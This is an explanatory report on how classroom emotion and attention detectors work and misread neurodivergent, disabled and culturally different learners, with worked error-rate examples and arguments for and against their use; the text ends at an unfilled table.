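# How classroom AI misreads the emotions and attention of neurodivergent, disabled and culturally different learners

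## How classroom systems infer emotion and attention, and how their errors are counted

Some classroom software estimates whether a learner is bored, confused, frustrated or paying attention. Researchers who study learning count boredom, confusion, frustration and concentration as affect, and they call a model that estimates such a state a detector. Sensor-based detectors use cameras, microphones or devices on the body to record signs such as the learner's facial expression, gaze, posture and voice. Log-based detectors use only what the learner does in the software, such as clicks, errors and pauses. Developers build both kinds from examples of how people look or act when they are bored or attentive. They have mostly gathered those examples from narrow groups, so how well the detectors work for anyone else has to be tested. The learners most at risk of being misread are disabled learners,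 learners from other cultures, and neurodivergent learners, whose minds work differently from the majority's, as in autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

In November 2026, a screenshot from Nanjing University's new "smart classroom" system spread online. China Digital Times, in *Translations* (2026), listed the statistics along its lower edge: 159 students expected, 95 present, and a "heads-up" rate of 92.63%, which comes to 88 raised heads and seven lowered ones. The blogger Ye Kefei gives the example of a student who bends over her textbook to concentrate on a passage. The system would count her among the seven and a classmate whose head is up while his mind wanders among the 88, so the rate can't be used to tell which of the two is working.

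### From signal to flag

*Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* (Ainebyona, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Soroti University in Uganda that has more steps than a simple heads-up count. A small camera at the front of the room takes a 640-by-480-pixel image every two seconds. A program finds each face in the image, cuts it out and shrinks it to a square 64 pixels wide. A neural network converts the square into features, which are numbers that summarise edges, textures and shapes, and uses them to compute the probabilities of engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration. A separate face-matching step identifies the student, and the program stores the state with the highest probability in that student's record. The lecturer sees the results on a dashboard, with bar charts for the class, a timeline of the lecture and a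 history for each student.

The network learns what boredom looks like only from labels. A label is the state that a person assigned to a piece of data, here a short video clip of a student. During training, software adjusts the network so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The developers then test it against other labels from the same collection. If the labellers were wrong about what boredom looks like, the network learns to repeat their mistakes, and the test counts those mistakes as correct answers.

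Many detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a learner counts as disengaged. A lower threshold flags more learners who have stopped paying attention, but also more who are working. The Soroti prototype accepts an identity match only if the face is close enough to a stored one, but it has no such threshold for emotion. It records whichever of its four emotion labels has the highest probability, so it can record a face as bored at a probability of 30%, and it has no category for "none of these" or "cannot tell".

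The chain ends in a flag, an output that singles out a learner. It may be a coloured box around a face, a prompt on the teacher's screen or a low weekly score. Every flag depends on a reference norm, the pattern of expression or behaviour that the system treats as the normal sign of a state. At Nanjing, the norm was simply that a raised head meant attention. In the Soroti prototype, the norm was whatever the faces labelled "engaged" had in common, and nobody ever stated what that was.

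### What the systems measure

*Energy-Efficient IoT Application for Real-Time Multi-Student Emotion Recognition* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can follow up to 50 faces at once, which the team tested in a primary, a secondary and a high school in Vietnam. It labels each face as happy, surprised, sad, angry, disgusted, afraid or neutral. None of these seven classes is boredom or attention, so a separate formula estimates engagement from the emotions of the whole class. The team reports 88% accuracy for this estimate. The formula needs its own justification, because a frightened or disgusted pupil may still be following the lesson.

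McStay argues in *Automated empathy in education* that systems use such categories because they are expedient. Programmers can fairly easily match facial features to a ready-made list of emotions, he writes, and a universal list suits a company that sells in many countries. The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 (2021) identified two assumptions behind the categories, that outward expressions reveal inner emotions and that people everywhere express the same distinct emotions in the same way. A large scientific review found the link between facial movements and emotions far too weak to support these assumptions.

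Measuring gaze and head pose depends less on psychological assumptions. A camera can detect with some reliability where a head is pointing, but inferring attention from that direction is a further leap. The same is true of posture. Peking University's *University of Science and Technology of China’s Smart Education Analysis System* reports that the system extracts classroom behaviour from video using skeleton action recognition, which reduces each body to a moving stick figure. Posture sensing is older than classroom cameras of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues trace it to a 2003 experiment in which researchers tried to infer a learner's interest from pressure-sensitive chairs.

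McStay describes a 2011 tutoring system that checked whether a spoken answer was correct and tried to detect whether the learner sounded certain. Peking University's *Sun Yat-sen University’s AI-powered Classroom Teaching Evaluation Reform System* describes a system that analyses speech, images and text, mainly to judge the teaching. In 2023 a team at Michigan State University received $600,000 to test wearable devices that record where preschool children are, which way their bodies face, how they move and when they speak. Will (2023) reported that the work would focus on children with developmental disabilities, including autism and ADHD, and aimed to show teachers social interactions they had missed. These researchers are designing for the learners most likely to differ from a reference norm.

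Other devices measure the body directly. Some record the skin's electrical conductivity, which changes with arousal. Headbands detect the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and their makers convert it into an attention level. These devices don't have to interpret facial expressions, but they still rely on a rule, also learned from examples, to convert measurements into a label such as "attentive".

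Log-based detectors use records of pupils' actions in software and need no camera. Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, built four for MATHia, Carnegie Learning's adaptive mathematics program. They computed 157 features from each pupil's action log, including counts of errors and attempts and changes in hint level. They prioritized the 20-second "clip" before the moment they wanted to classify and used earlier actions as context. Such a detector can misinterpret a pause, because a pupil working something out on paper leaves the same gap in the log as one looking out of the window.

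Mixed systems combine several of these signals. Affective AutoTutor, a research tutor of the 2010s, used students' faces, body movement and patterns of interaction to detect boredom, confusion and frustration, and responded with encouragement. According to McStay, Intel's design has three inputs: appearance (face, head and upper body), interaction (mouse and keyboard use) and time to action (how long the student takes over a task).

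### Where schools and universities have used them

China has the longest public record of such systems. From December 2017, Hanwang Education piloted its "Class Care System" in seven schools. A camera above the blackboard photographed the class once a second, and software classified each pupil's behaviour as listening, answering questions, writing, interacting with others or sleeping. Pupils received a weekly score that teachers and parents could see on a phone. In Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom*, a company manager shows a reporter one boy's report. The boy had spent 94.08% of class time focusing, compared with 84.64% for his grade, but had answered only one question in English class, so the manager suggested that "maybe his parents and teacher should do something". A leaked image from the system shows a student with his head in his desk drawer, surrounded by a red box labelled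 "Distracted".

A second system, supplied by the surveillance camera maker Hikvision, went into Hangzhou No. 11, a high school in Zhejiang province, in May 2018. The software recognised six behaviours, including reading, raising a hand and lying on the desk, and seven facial expressions. A technician at Hanwang, a competitor, said it scanned once every 30 seconds. Sixth Tone found that a screen on the classroom wall displayed each student's score, and Radio Free Asia's *High School Students in Eastern China to Get Facial Monitoring in Class* adds that the system alerted the teacher to very inattentive or sleepy behaviour. Around 2019 an elite primary school in Hangzhou had pupils wear brainwave-reading headbands, and The China Project's *Inside China’s ‘AI classrooms’* describes a school in Shanghai that did the same.

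American projects from these years were smaller. Northeastern University's *Facial recognition heads to class* describes a system of several cameras designed by a computing professor at Guilford College. It would take attendance, detect students who were bored, distracted or confused, and save clips of five to ten seconds as a record. In 2022 Intel joined with Classroom Technologies, whose product Class runs on top of Zoom, but the companies had only planned a test. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Intel claimed its software could use students' facial expressions and how they were handling the material to tell whether they were bored, distracted or confused.

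By 2026 the most widespread practice on record was simply counting heads in Chinese universities. Nanjing University's contract was worth more than 31.5 million yuan and covered 113 classrooms. Shen Bin's (沈彬) commentary *一流学府何必强求抬头率？* (2026) mentions a teacher who told a class that attendance data from the system would affect grades. The university denied this on 4 November. Caixin's (财新网) *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) reported the university's statement that the system no longer counts raised heads and does not recognise faces without authorisation.

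China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), in *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026), reports that many universities regularly use automatic counts of attendance, raised heads and filled front rows, and that Jiangnan University, Shenyang Institute of Technology and Ningxia Institute of Science and Technology are among those using AI in routine inspections of teaching. The consequences vary, and a professor at one university in Shaanxi said that it uses the numbers for neither teachers' pay nor students' grades. Another lecturer described a system that can flag a student who seems to be playing a game, because the phone is held sideways, but cannot tell whether someone at a laptop is taking notes, so a teacher has to go and check. He Tao (何涛), in *壹快评｜大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控* (2026), cites a university that credits its system with a 14% rise in student attention. If the university measures attention by raised heads, students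 could produce the same rise by learning to sit up without paying more attention.

Few uses of cameras to score engagement are documented outside China. *Camera-Based AI in UK Classrooms* (2026), a survey of public evidence by the research unit of the education-technology vendor Constructor, found no verified British school or university that routinely scored engagement by camera as of July. Privacy International's world map, *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools* (November 2026), lists engagement among the uses of face-reading cameras, but the examples it describes in detail concern attendance, school meals and entry to buildings. Log-based detection attracts less notice because it needs no new equipment. One method of classroom observation alone has been used to build detectors for more than two dozen online learning systems.

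### Where the labels come from

That method is one of four common ways to obtain labels, and they differ in what a developer can learn from them. The oldest uses posed photographs. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that recognition systems usually rely on actors who adopt what they think is a happy, sad or angry look, and Nguyen and colleagues describe AffectNet, a large standard collection of face images, as mainly Western and posed or semi-controlled. From such pictures a developer learns which expressions people use to communicate an emotion, whether or not they feel it.

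Outside raters work from recordings of real behaviour. The Soroti team (Ainebyona and colleagues) took its clips from DAiSEE, a collection of videos of online learners in which each clip has separate scores for boredom, engagement, confusion and frustration. These scores record how a learner on screen looks to a stranger. The team needed one label per clip and chose the state with the highest score. In four of the five sample rows in the paper, boredom and engagement are tied at 2, and all four clips were labelled "boredom". The paper does not mention ties, and the most likely explanation is that boredom comes first in the table. The network therefore received these clips as examples of boredom, although raters had scored the learners as equally engaged.

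Trained observers in the room can see more: the task, the neighbours, what the teacher has just said. The Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol, or BROMP, is the standard method. An observer looks at one student at a time, judges the student's state at that moment, enters it in a phone app and goes on to the next student. To gain certification, observers have to agree with one another. Those in the MATHia study reached a kappa above 0.6, kappa being a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. They watched 163 middle-school students over five class periods. Engaged concentration made up 71% of their observations, confusion 13%, boredom 10% and frustration 5%. (The paper gives 591 both as the number of all observations and as the number for engaged concentration. Its percentages fit only the second reading, with a total of 830.)

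Kappa measures how much observers agree, not whether they are right. Two people who both believe that a blank face means boredom will agree about every blank face. That belief may be accurate enough for most students, but for a student whose face is usually still, it would produce labels that are consistent and wrong. The certification would not catch these errors because nobody in the procedure asks the student.

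Self-report is the only kind of label that draws on what learners know about their own states. Detectors trained on data from actors, raters or observers lack this information. To collect self-reports, the software can interrupt to ask how a learner feels, or a researcher can replay a recording afterwards and ask the learner to go through it. But the interruption breaks the concentration it is meant to measure, memory fades, some learners don't want to admit they were bored, and some struggle to name what they feel, so a careful researcher would not treat self-report as the final truth.

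### How to count the errors

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of all cases in which the detector and the label agree. An invented example shows how much this figure can leave out. A school has 900 non-autistic learners and 100 autistic learners, and a fifth of each group is off task. Assume for now that the labels are correct. The detector flags 80% of the off-task learners in each group, but it also flags 10% of the non-autistic learners who are working and 30% of the autistic learners who are working.

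| | Non-autistic | Autistic |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 900 | 100 |
| Off task, flagged | 144 | 16 |
| Off task, not flagged | 36 | 4 |
| Working, flagged | 72 | 24 |
| Working, not flagged | 648 | 56 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 60% |

The detector is right about 864 of the 1,000 learners, so its accuracy is 86.4%, but a program that never flagged anybody would score 80%. Accuracy would also change little if the detector treated the smaller group better. If the developers cut the autistic learners' false-alarm rate to that of everyone else, 16 fewer learners would be wrongly flagged and accuracy would rise only to 88%.

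Two rates describe the errors better. The false alarm rate is the share of learners not in a given state whom the detector wrongly labels as being in it. This is 72 of 720 (10%) in one group and 24 of 80 (30%) in the other. The miss rate is the share of learners in the state whom the detector fails to identify. This is a fifth in both groups, so an audit that compared only miss rates would find no difference between them.

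A teacher sees flags on the screen, not the detector's error rates, so she also needs to know what share of the flags are wrong. Of the 216 flags on non-autistic learners, 72 (33%) are wrong. Of the 40 on autistic learners, 24 (60%) are wrong, so a flagged autistic learner is more likely than not to have been working. These shares also depend on how common the state is. If a tenth of learners were off task and the detector's rates stayed the same, 53% of the flags on non-autistic learners and 77% of those on autistic learners would be wrong. A tenth is plausible, since it is the share of boredom that observers found in the MATHia classrooms.

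Researchers who do not want to choose a threshold often report AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector gives a random learner who is in the state a higher score than a random learner who is not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The detector in the example has only two scores, flag and no flag, so ties are common and each counts as half. For non-autistic learners, the detector ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and ties with probability 0.26, so the AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. For autistic learners, the same calculation gives 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75.

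The log-based detectors in Nasiar and colleagues' MATHia study had AUCs of 0.65 for confusion, 0.66 for engaged concentration, 0.68 for boredom and 0.74 for frustration, which the paper describes as comparable to earlier detectors of this type. An AUC of 0.68 means that, given one moment when a student was bored and one when a student was not, the detector scores the bored moment higher about two times in three. The study treated a difference in AUC of 0.1 between groups as a sign of bias. The confusion detector differed by that much, with 0.72 for boys and 0.62 for girls. But only 13 students had described themselves as boys and 21 as girls, and the paper rightly presents such gaps as differences to investigate in a larger study.

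A detector can have the same AUC for two groups and still flag them at very different rates. Suppose it gives every autistic learner a score 0.2 higher than it would give a non-autistic learner in the same state. The order of scores within the autistic group does not change, so neither does the group's AUC. But the school applies one threshold to everybody, so more autistic learners who are working score above it, and their false alarm rate rises. To know what will happen in its own classrooms, a school needs the false alarm and miss rates for each group at the threshold it plans to use.

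How to interpret an accuracy figure also depends on who was in the test. The Soroti prototype was 89.5% accurate on 276 images. Its developers took ten frames from each clip, pooled all the frames, and then split the pool into training and test images. They describe no step that kept frames from the same clip together, so the network was very probably tested on faces that were also in its training images, captured seconds apart. Nasiar and colleagues put all of each student's data in either the training set or the test set. Their lower figures therefore describe performance on students new to the detector, which is closer to what happens when a school starts using a system.

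### Three sources of unequal error

A system can have a false alarm rate of 30% in one group and 10% in another for any of three reasons, and a fix for one does nothing for the others.

The sensor may fail to capture the learner. The Soroti camera stands at the front because the software works best on faces that look towards it. The program may not find the face of a learner who holds the page close to her eyes, rests her chin in her hand or sits at an angle in a wheelchair. The programmer decides what the system does next. One system records nothing, so the learner drops out of the data, while another counts a lowered head.

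A system can also misread a student when its sensor works correctly, because the same sign can mean different things in different people. A critic quoted in The College Fix's *New facial recognition AI classroom management tool prompts concerns* gives the example of a student with ADHD, who may fidget or look around and so appear distracted, "but such a conclusion would be wrong". The error comes from the reference norm, which equates stillness with attention, so a sharper camera would only measure the fidgeting more precisely. The critic expects the same problem for students whose cultural background differs from the developers'. Log-based detectors can make the same error when a learner normally works more slowly or less regularly than the pupils in the training data.

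Finally, the labels themselves may be wrong. This error is the hardest to find because it affects the test data as well as the training data. If human observers had also misread ten of the 24 autistic learners whom the detector flagged while they were working, and had labelled them off task, those ten would count as correct detections. The measured false alarm rate for autistic learners would fall from 30% to 20% (14 of 70), the miss rate from 20% to 13%, and the share of wrong flags from 60% to 35%, close to the 33% for everyone else. The detector would be unchanged and would still wrongly flag the same 24 learners.

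An auditor can check for each of these problems separately. A developer can detect capture failures by counting the frames without a usable face in each group. If a sign means something different in one group, that group will have a higher false alarm rate, provided the labels are sound. To check the labels, the auditor needs a second account of the same moments from someone who does not share the observers' assumptions, starting with the learner.

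## The case for keeping emotion inference out of classrooms

ARTICLE 19 thinks schools should not use emotion detectors at all. Its *Emotion recognition technology report* calls the technology "pseudoscientific" and warns of "enormous potential for harm". Privacy International's *Emotion recognition deployed in China's schools* reports that ARTICLE 19 wants a worldwide ban on the sale and use of such systems. The European Union has a narrower ban in its AI Act, which prohibits systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, as Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* explains.

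Emotion inference can be criticized as bad science and, separately, as harmful. A detector that is always right could still do a great deal of damage, while one that only guesses does little if nobody acts on its guesses. Disability scholars also object that a system built around a reference norm treats difference as a deficiency even when its output is correct. Better science could in principle resolve the objection that emotion inference is pseudoscience, but not the objections about power and norms, and it might strengthen the one about power.

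### Do faces show what people feel?

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) tested the common belief that each emotion has its own facial expression. They examined more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science, whose journal published the review. They focused on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise because researchers have studied these far more than any other emotions.

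Concluding that a person is angry because they are scowling is what the review calls a reverse inference. In experiments, researchers usually make people angry and record how many of them scowl, which gives the probability that an angry person scowls. A detector needs the probability that a scowling person is angry, and the two can be very different.

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for trusting such an inference. Reliability means that people in a given emotional state usually make the expected face; if they don't, a detector will miss many of them. Specificity means that people rarely make that face in any other state; if they often do, a detector will raise false alarms. Generalisability means that both results hold up in other studies and populations. The fourth, validity in the strict sense, requires independent evidence that people really were in that state. Researchers have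 almost never looked for that evidence, so the review tests only the first three conditions.

The largest analysis in the review combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants and found that people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with figures for single emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. The reviewers count reliability of 20% to 39% as weak support for the common belief and 70% or more as strong. Barrett put scowling in anger at about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), while Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* puts it at 30% for adults in urban cultures. Children may scowl even less. When researchers filmed families at home for four days, children scowled 16.2% of the time in situations that counted as anger, but they raised their voices 42% of the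 time, which a camera without a microphone would mostly have missed.

Specificity is largely unknown, because few studies report how often people make a facial expression when they are not in the expected state. The review mentions that people also scowl when confused or concentrating, and pupils often do both. Suppose pupils are angry in 40 of 1,000 observed moments and scowl in a quarter of those, which makes 10 angry scowls. Suppose they also scowl in 5% of the other 960 moments, which adds 48. A detector that recognised every scowl and flagged it as anger would be right about only 10 of the 58 scowls (17%), and would miss 30 of the 40 angry moments.

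Schools are more interested in boredom and confusion than in anger, but the evidence for reading these states from faces is thinner. Some researchers have proposed typical faces for both. The bored face has drooping eyelids and a tilted head, often with a slouch and a hand under the chin. The confused face has lowered brows and narrowed eyelids, which are also part of the standard face for anger. Barrett and colleagues found too few studies of spontaneous facial movements in states outside the main six emotions to judge reliability or specificity. A company that sells a boredom detector therefore can't rely on research on anger or happiness, where the evidence is also weak.

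On generalisability, the reviewers found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in a small, remote society. They did find that people pose emotions much more uniformly than they express them. When asked to show anger or surprise, people from several countries made something close to the textbook face, but they mostly did not during real emotional episodes. This matters for any detector trained on posed photographs. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) argues that research with posed faces has confused three questions: what faces people make, how accurately others infer their feelings, and how others respond to a face regardless of what the person feels. A detector trained on viewers' labels for such pictures can be used to answer only the third question.

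Replacing the camera with a wristband would not avoid the problem, because the skin's electrical conductivity can rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and it also rises during other emotions.

### How defenders of typical expressions reply

The main scientific reply comes from researchers who think that some emotions have typical expressions shared by all humans. They accept that people vary. The psychologists Keltner and Cordaro, whom the review quotes, wrote that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and emotions. In their view, a typical face exists but is modified by cultural conventions, efforts to hide a feeling, or something like a local dialect. They also think the usual six faces are too narrow a test. Keltner and colleagues argue for more than 20 expressions, many involving the head, body and voice as well as the face. A commentary published with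 the 2019 review made a similar argument, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* mentions its examples of embarrassed smiles and sympathetic sounds.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* has the best evidence for this reply. Its researchers showed 2,185 evocative videos to people in North America, Europe and Japan, and recorded their faces and what they said they felt. Participants reported at least 21 distinct kinds of experience. The researchers could predict the average experience of a video from the average facial response to it, with what they call "remarkable accuracy". Facial movements largely had the same meaning across cultures, although many expressions were subtler in Japan.

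This seriously challenges the view that faces carry no information about feelings, but Barrett and colleagues never claimed that. It is less useful to a school than it may seem, because the strong predictions are for averages over many viewers of the same video, while a flag concerns one pupil, and the experiment also found high variability between individuals. An estimate for a whole class is closer to those averages, but it mostly reflects the majority, so a few pupils with different expressions would hardly affect it. The theory that people modify a typical face allows for a pupil who hides her frustration because of a social rule, but the camera would still miss it.

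Other recent work supports the review. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers judged the emotions differently when they could also read the scenario. In Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, Barrett gives the example of wide eyes, which may mean anger or surprise depending on the situation. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* cites a meta-analysis that found modest to low agreement between facial expressions and the emotions people reported. It adds that many facial expressions are comments addressed to other people. A "sad" face may show disappointment in someone,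 and an "angry" one may condemn what they did. A pupil working alone at a screen has nobody to address, which is one reason to expect her face to be less informative.

The case against cameras that diagnose emotion from a pupil's face is therefore strong on present evidence. A developer could overturn it by showing that the system's estimates agreed with good independent evidence of what learners felt, in ordinary lessons and with learners new to the system.

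### Why an accurate detector could still be wrong to use

McStay accepts much of the scientific criticism but writes that pseudoscience "is not the core problem". He worries about how companies will respond to the criticism. If the meaning of a face depends on the situation, the obvious remedy is to collect more data about the situation: who else is present, who is teaching, what the local customs are, what is happening in the child's body and how the child has behaved before. Each addition might make the estimate more accurate, but it would also give the school and the software company more knowledge of the child.

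The argument from power begins with compulsory attendance. A customer who dislikes a shop's cameras can go elsewhere, but a pupil can't leave a lesson. Pupils also don't choose the software, its settings or who receives the results. People ordinarily decide whether to tell others that they are bored, or upset about something at home. McStay thinks that human flourishing requires this "mental and emotional reserve", and a detector removes it most completely when its reading is correct. He cites General Comment No. 25, a 2021 United Nations text on children's rights in the digital environment, which treats emotion analytics as an interference with privacy and freedom of thought.

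Contesting the result is also hard. A pupil can dispute an essay mark by pointing to the essay, but she has only her own word against a record that she was "bored at 10.14". *What is the Point of Fairness?* (Bennett and Keyes, 2019), discussing image-recognition tools for blind people, notes that people often defer to technology even when they have information that contradicts it. A busy teacher with a dashboard is in much the same position. For an autistic pupil or one with ADHD, the most convincing defence may be to explain the diagnosis. Disabled people often think carefully about whether and how to disclose a disability, and a wrong flag can force that decision.

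An accurate system could take away a pupil's choice about whether to disclose a disability. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) describes a patent held by HireVue, which sells AI video interviews to employers, for a system that would identify disabled people from their speech, mannerisms and tone without their consent. Even if a classroom detector isn't designed to do this, someone may be able to infer a diagnosis from months of data on how a pupil moves and where she looks.

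Pupils who can't refuse to be watched may pretend to be engaged. McStay reports that ARTICLE 19 found pupils under Hanwang's Class Care System feigning interest and gaming the system to win rewards. He calls this a chilling effect, meaning that people censor themselves because they expect to be watched. Their teachers gained little, because they couldn't tell from a report of inattention whether the material or the delivery was dull, and the systems didn't suggest how to improve either.

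McStay argues that groups can have a right to privacy too, in answer to vendors who say they report only class totals, which nobody can trace to an individual. Pupils may also behave as if someone were watching them even if the software doesn't store their names. And a company can use estimates of children's emotions to train products unrelated to education, such as systems that test how people respond to advertisements.

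Teachers have always read pupils' faces, and pupils can't opt out of that either. But a teacher's impression usually fades by the end of the day, the pupil can respond to it on the spot, and parents don't receive it as a percentage. The argument against emotion inference is therefore strongest when systems record estimates, compare pupils and pass the results on. McStay goes further and concludes that these technologies are incompatible with present and near-future social values. His reasons are less convincing for a tool that a learner may refuse and whose estimates only she can see and delete.

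### What a correct output can do to a learner who is different

Whittaker and colleagues drew on a 2019 workshop of disability scholars and AI developers. They use the social model of disability, which locates disability in surroundings and attitudes that exclude people, whereas the medical model locates it in a defect of the individual. For example, a pupil may rock in her chair to help regulate sensation or emotion, which is known as stimming. Her rocking is a symptom under the medical model, but under the social model much of the trouble comes from a classroom where everyone has to sit still. They apply the same thinking to software, arguing that an AI model trained on typical cases defines what is typical, and people who don't fit become outliers.

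Their best-known example comes from the scholar Jutta Treviranus. She showed several models for guiding self-driving cars footage of a friend who often pushes her wheelchair backwards. Every model's decision would have run the friend over. The developers said the models were immature. When Treviranus later tested improved versions, they produced the same result with greater confidence, presumably because they had been trained on more examples of wheelchairs moving in the usual direction.

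The example shows that more data of the same kind can make a system more confident about typical behavior and worse at handling exceptions. It doesn't quite prove Whittaker and colleagues' conclusion that no amount of additional data can solve this problem, because footage of people who push themselves backwards might well have corrected the models' mistake.

Their examples of software for autistic people make the point better, because they don't depend on the software making mistakes. These programs coach users to make eye contact and show emotions on their faces, then use emotion recognition to score their progress. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, the programs would still treat non-autistic expression as the goal and its absence as a failing. They would also place all the work of being understood on autistic people, although the double empathy problem, the idea that autistic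 and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, suggests that both sides have work to do.

A classroom detector can do the same even when its number is correct. Suppose it reports accurately that a pupil with ADHD concentrated for 60% of the week, against 85% for her year group. Hanwang's reports to parents made this kind of comparison. A few intense bursts of concentration may have been enough for the pupil to learn everything she was supposed to, but the report still shows a shortfall of 25 points. Whoever designed the report chose steady concentration as the standard, and nothing in the data shows that it is the right one.

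### Why equal error rates leave the norm in place

Bennett and Keyes make a related criticism of how the field usually defines fairness. Under that definition, a system is fair if two people who differ only in disability get the same result. When they don't, developers assume the system has a fault and look for more representative data or a better way to handle outliers. They can do this without asking whether the system should be making the judgement.

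Bennett and Keyes illustrate this with research on software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and behaviour. Existing diagnoses skew towards white boys, so a model trained on them may miss girls and children from ethnic minorities. A developer concerned with fairness would diversify the data. But the software would then strengthen the power of the people who diagnose and give even less weight to what patients say about themselves. More children would also receive a label that can bring harmful therapies as well as support. Bennett and Keyes want designers to ask about justice instead, including who has power over whom and what follows from the label.

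The argument also applies to the detector from the earlier example, which gave every autistic learner a score 0.2 higher than a non-autistic learner in the same state. A school could equalise both error rates by raising the threshold for autistic learners by 0.2, which would make the detector fair by the usual measures. But the school would need a list of its autistic pupils to do this, and the software would still add 0.2 to their scores because they are autistic. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) allows limited uses of disability data to protect people, and this might be one of them. The paper also cautions that fairness metrics concentrate on what is measurable and can't replace judgement about outcomes and remedies.

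Error rates still matter. In the invented school, equal false alarm rates would spare 16 autistic learners a wrong flag. Bennett and Keyes themselves call fairness an improvement over doing nothing.

Another difficulty is that schools need norms. A teacher who expects most seven-year-olds to read simple sentences will notice a child who needs help, and a school that refused to compare children might leave that child without it. The disability scholars' argument is more persuasive about norms for how a learner should look or behave while learning than about norms for what she should eventually be able to do.

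Teachers also have narrow ideas of normal behaviour, but software can keep an old category in use where few people can see or change it. Whittaker and colleagues illustrate the difference with the history of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, which listed homosexuality as a disorder from 1952 until 1973. Editors removed it after protests by gay activists, who could read the entry and argue with it. A company could update a program much faster than psychiatrists revised their manual, but somebody would first have to know what the norm is, and a system like the Soroti prototype has no written entry that people can read.

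### Detectors that read no faces

Log-based detectors show how far these objections reach, because a ban based only on the weakness of facial evidence would leave them alone.

The review's conditions for inferring emotion also apply to clicks and pauses, although its figures on scowls and smiles do not. A program that concludes from a long pause that a pupil is bored is making a reverse inference, and its developer still has to show that bored pupils usually pause, that other pupils rarely do, and that both findings hold for pupils unlike those in the training data. Facial expressions can also affect the software through its training labels. If one of the MATHia observers mistook a still face for boredom, the software would learn to associate that pupil's clicks with boredom. The scientific objection is weaker here than it is for cameras, but the detectors' AUCs are modest enough that it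 still matters.

The argument from power is also somewhat weaker here. A school already has good reason to see how a pupil answered a question, and she doesn't have to control her face or posture while she works. She may be able to contest an estimate with evidence, such as the sheet of paper she was working on during a pause. But she is less likely to know that the software is estimating her feelings, because there is no camera to notice. McStay rightly counts data from the software itself as part of automated empathy. How much power the estimate gives others over the pupil depends on what happens to it. It gives them little if the software offers a hint and then deletes the estimate, but a great deal if the software sends a year of "frustrated" and "disengaged" labels to her next school.

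The objection to norms applies even without emotion inference. Whittaker and colleagues report that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform where people do small online tasks for pay, has rejected disabled workers because they worked more slowly than average. Such platforms often use speed to weed out spammers. The timing was presumably accurate, and no camera was involved. The harm came from treating an average pace as the sign of a genuine worker. A mathematics program could apply the same rule to a pupil who types with a single switch. Even if developers corrected the program so that it classified her as concentrating, it could still rank her by tasks completed per hour and show her teacher that she was behind.

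## The case for improving detectors and putting some under the learner's control

Two groups of researchers accept that detectors make serious errors but think some are worth building, and a general ban would prevent that. Learning researchers want software that responds to boredom and confusion as well as to wrong answers. Assistive technology researchers want sensors for people whose distress others fail to notice. The groups overlap. For example, Rosalind Picard of MIT, whose 1997 book *Affective Computing* named the field, belongs mainly to the second group, but she also co-wrote *AutoTutor detects and responds to learners affective and cognitive states* (D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues, 2008), which describes an emotion-sensitive tutor.

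### Why learning researchers want detectors

D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues set out the learning researchers' case in *I Feel Your Pain*. Two co-authors, Ryan Baker and Jaclyn Ocumpaugh, are among the three people after whom the BROMP observation method is named. The researchers doubt that feelings directly change how much anyone learns. They think feelings affect learning through thinking. An anxious pupil, for example, uses working memory on her fear of failing and has less left for the problem. Software that tracks only right and wrong answers can't respond to that, and they suggest this may be one reason tutoring programs had stopped becoming much more effective.

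Attention matters in a similar way. In *Breaking out of the Lab*, Hutt, Krasich and colleagues cite estimates that students' minds wander for at least 20% to 30% of a lesson. They also cite an analysis of 25 studies of learning with technology, in which mind wandering and learning had a correlation of −0.24. This link is modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in learning, and some of it may arise because students who don't understand a lesson are likely to drift off as a result.

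A good teacher notices when a pupil has drifted off and asks her a question. But one teacher can't watch thirty pupils at their screens all the time, and software can.

These researchers treat detectors' errors as something to measure and reduce. Gautam Biswas's group at Vanderbilt University tested two face-reading models in three learning environments and found that camera angle, lighting, image resolution and skin tone all significantly affected the models' estimates (Ashwin, Sanda and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges of applying computer vision for emotion detection in educational settings*). Better data may reduce some of these errors, but D'Mello and Baker's group writes that detection "is unlikely to ever reach perfection". The researchers' case therefore depends on whether an imperfect detector helps anyone learn.

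### What detection has added to learning

The review by D'Mello and colleagues covers four systems that sensed a learner's state and responded to it, but gives no effect sizes for them.

| System | Learners | What it sensed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
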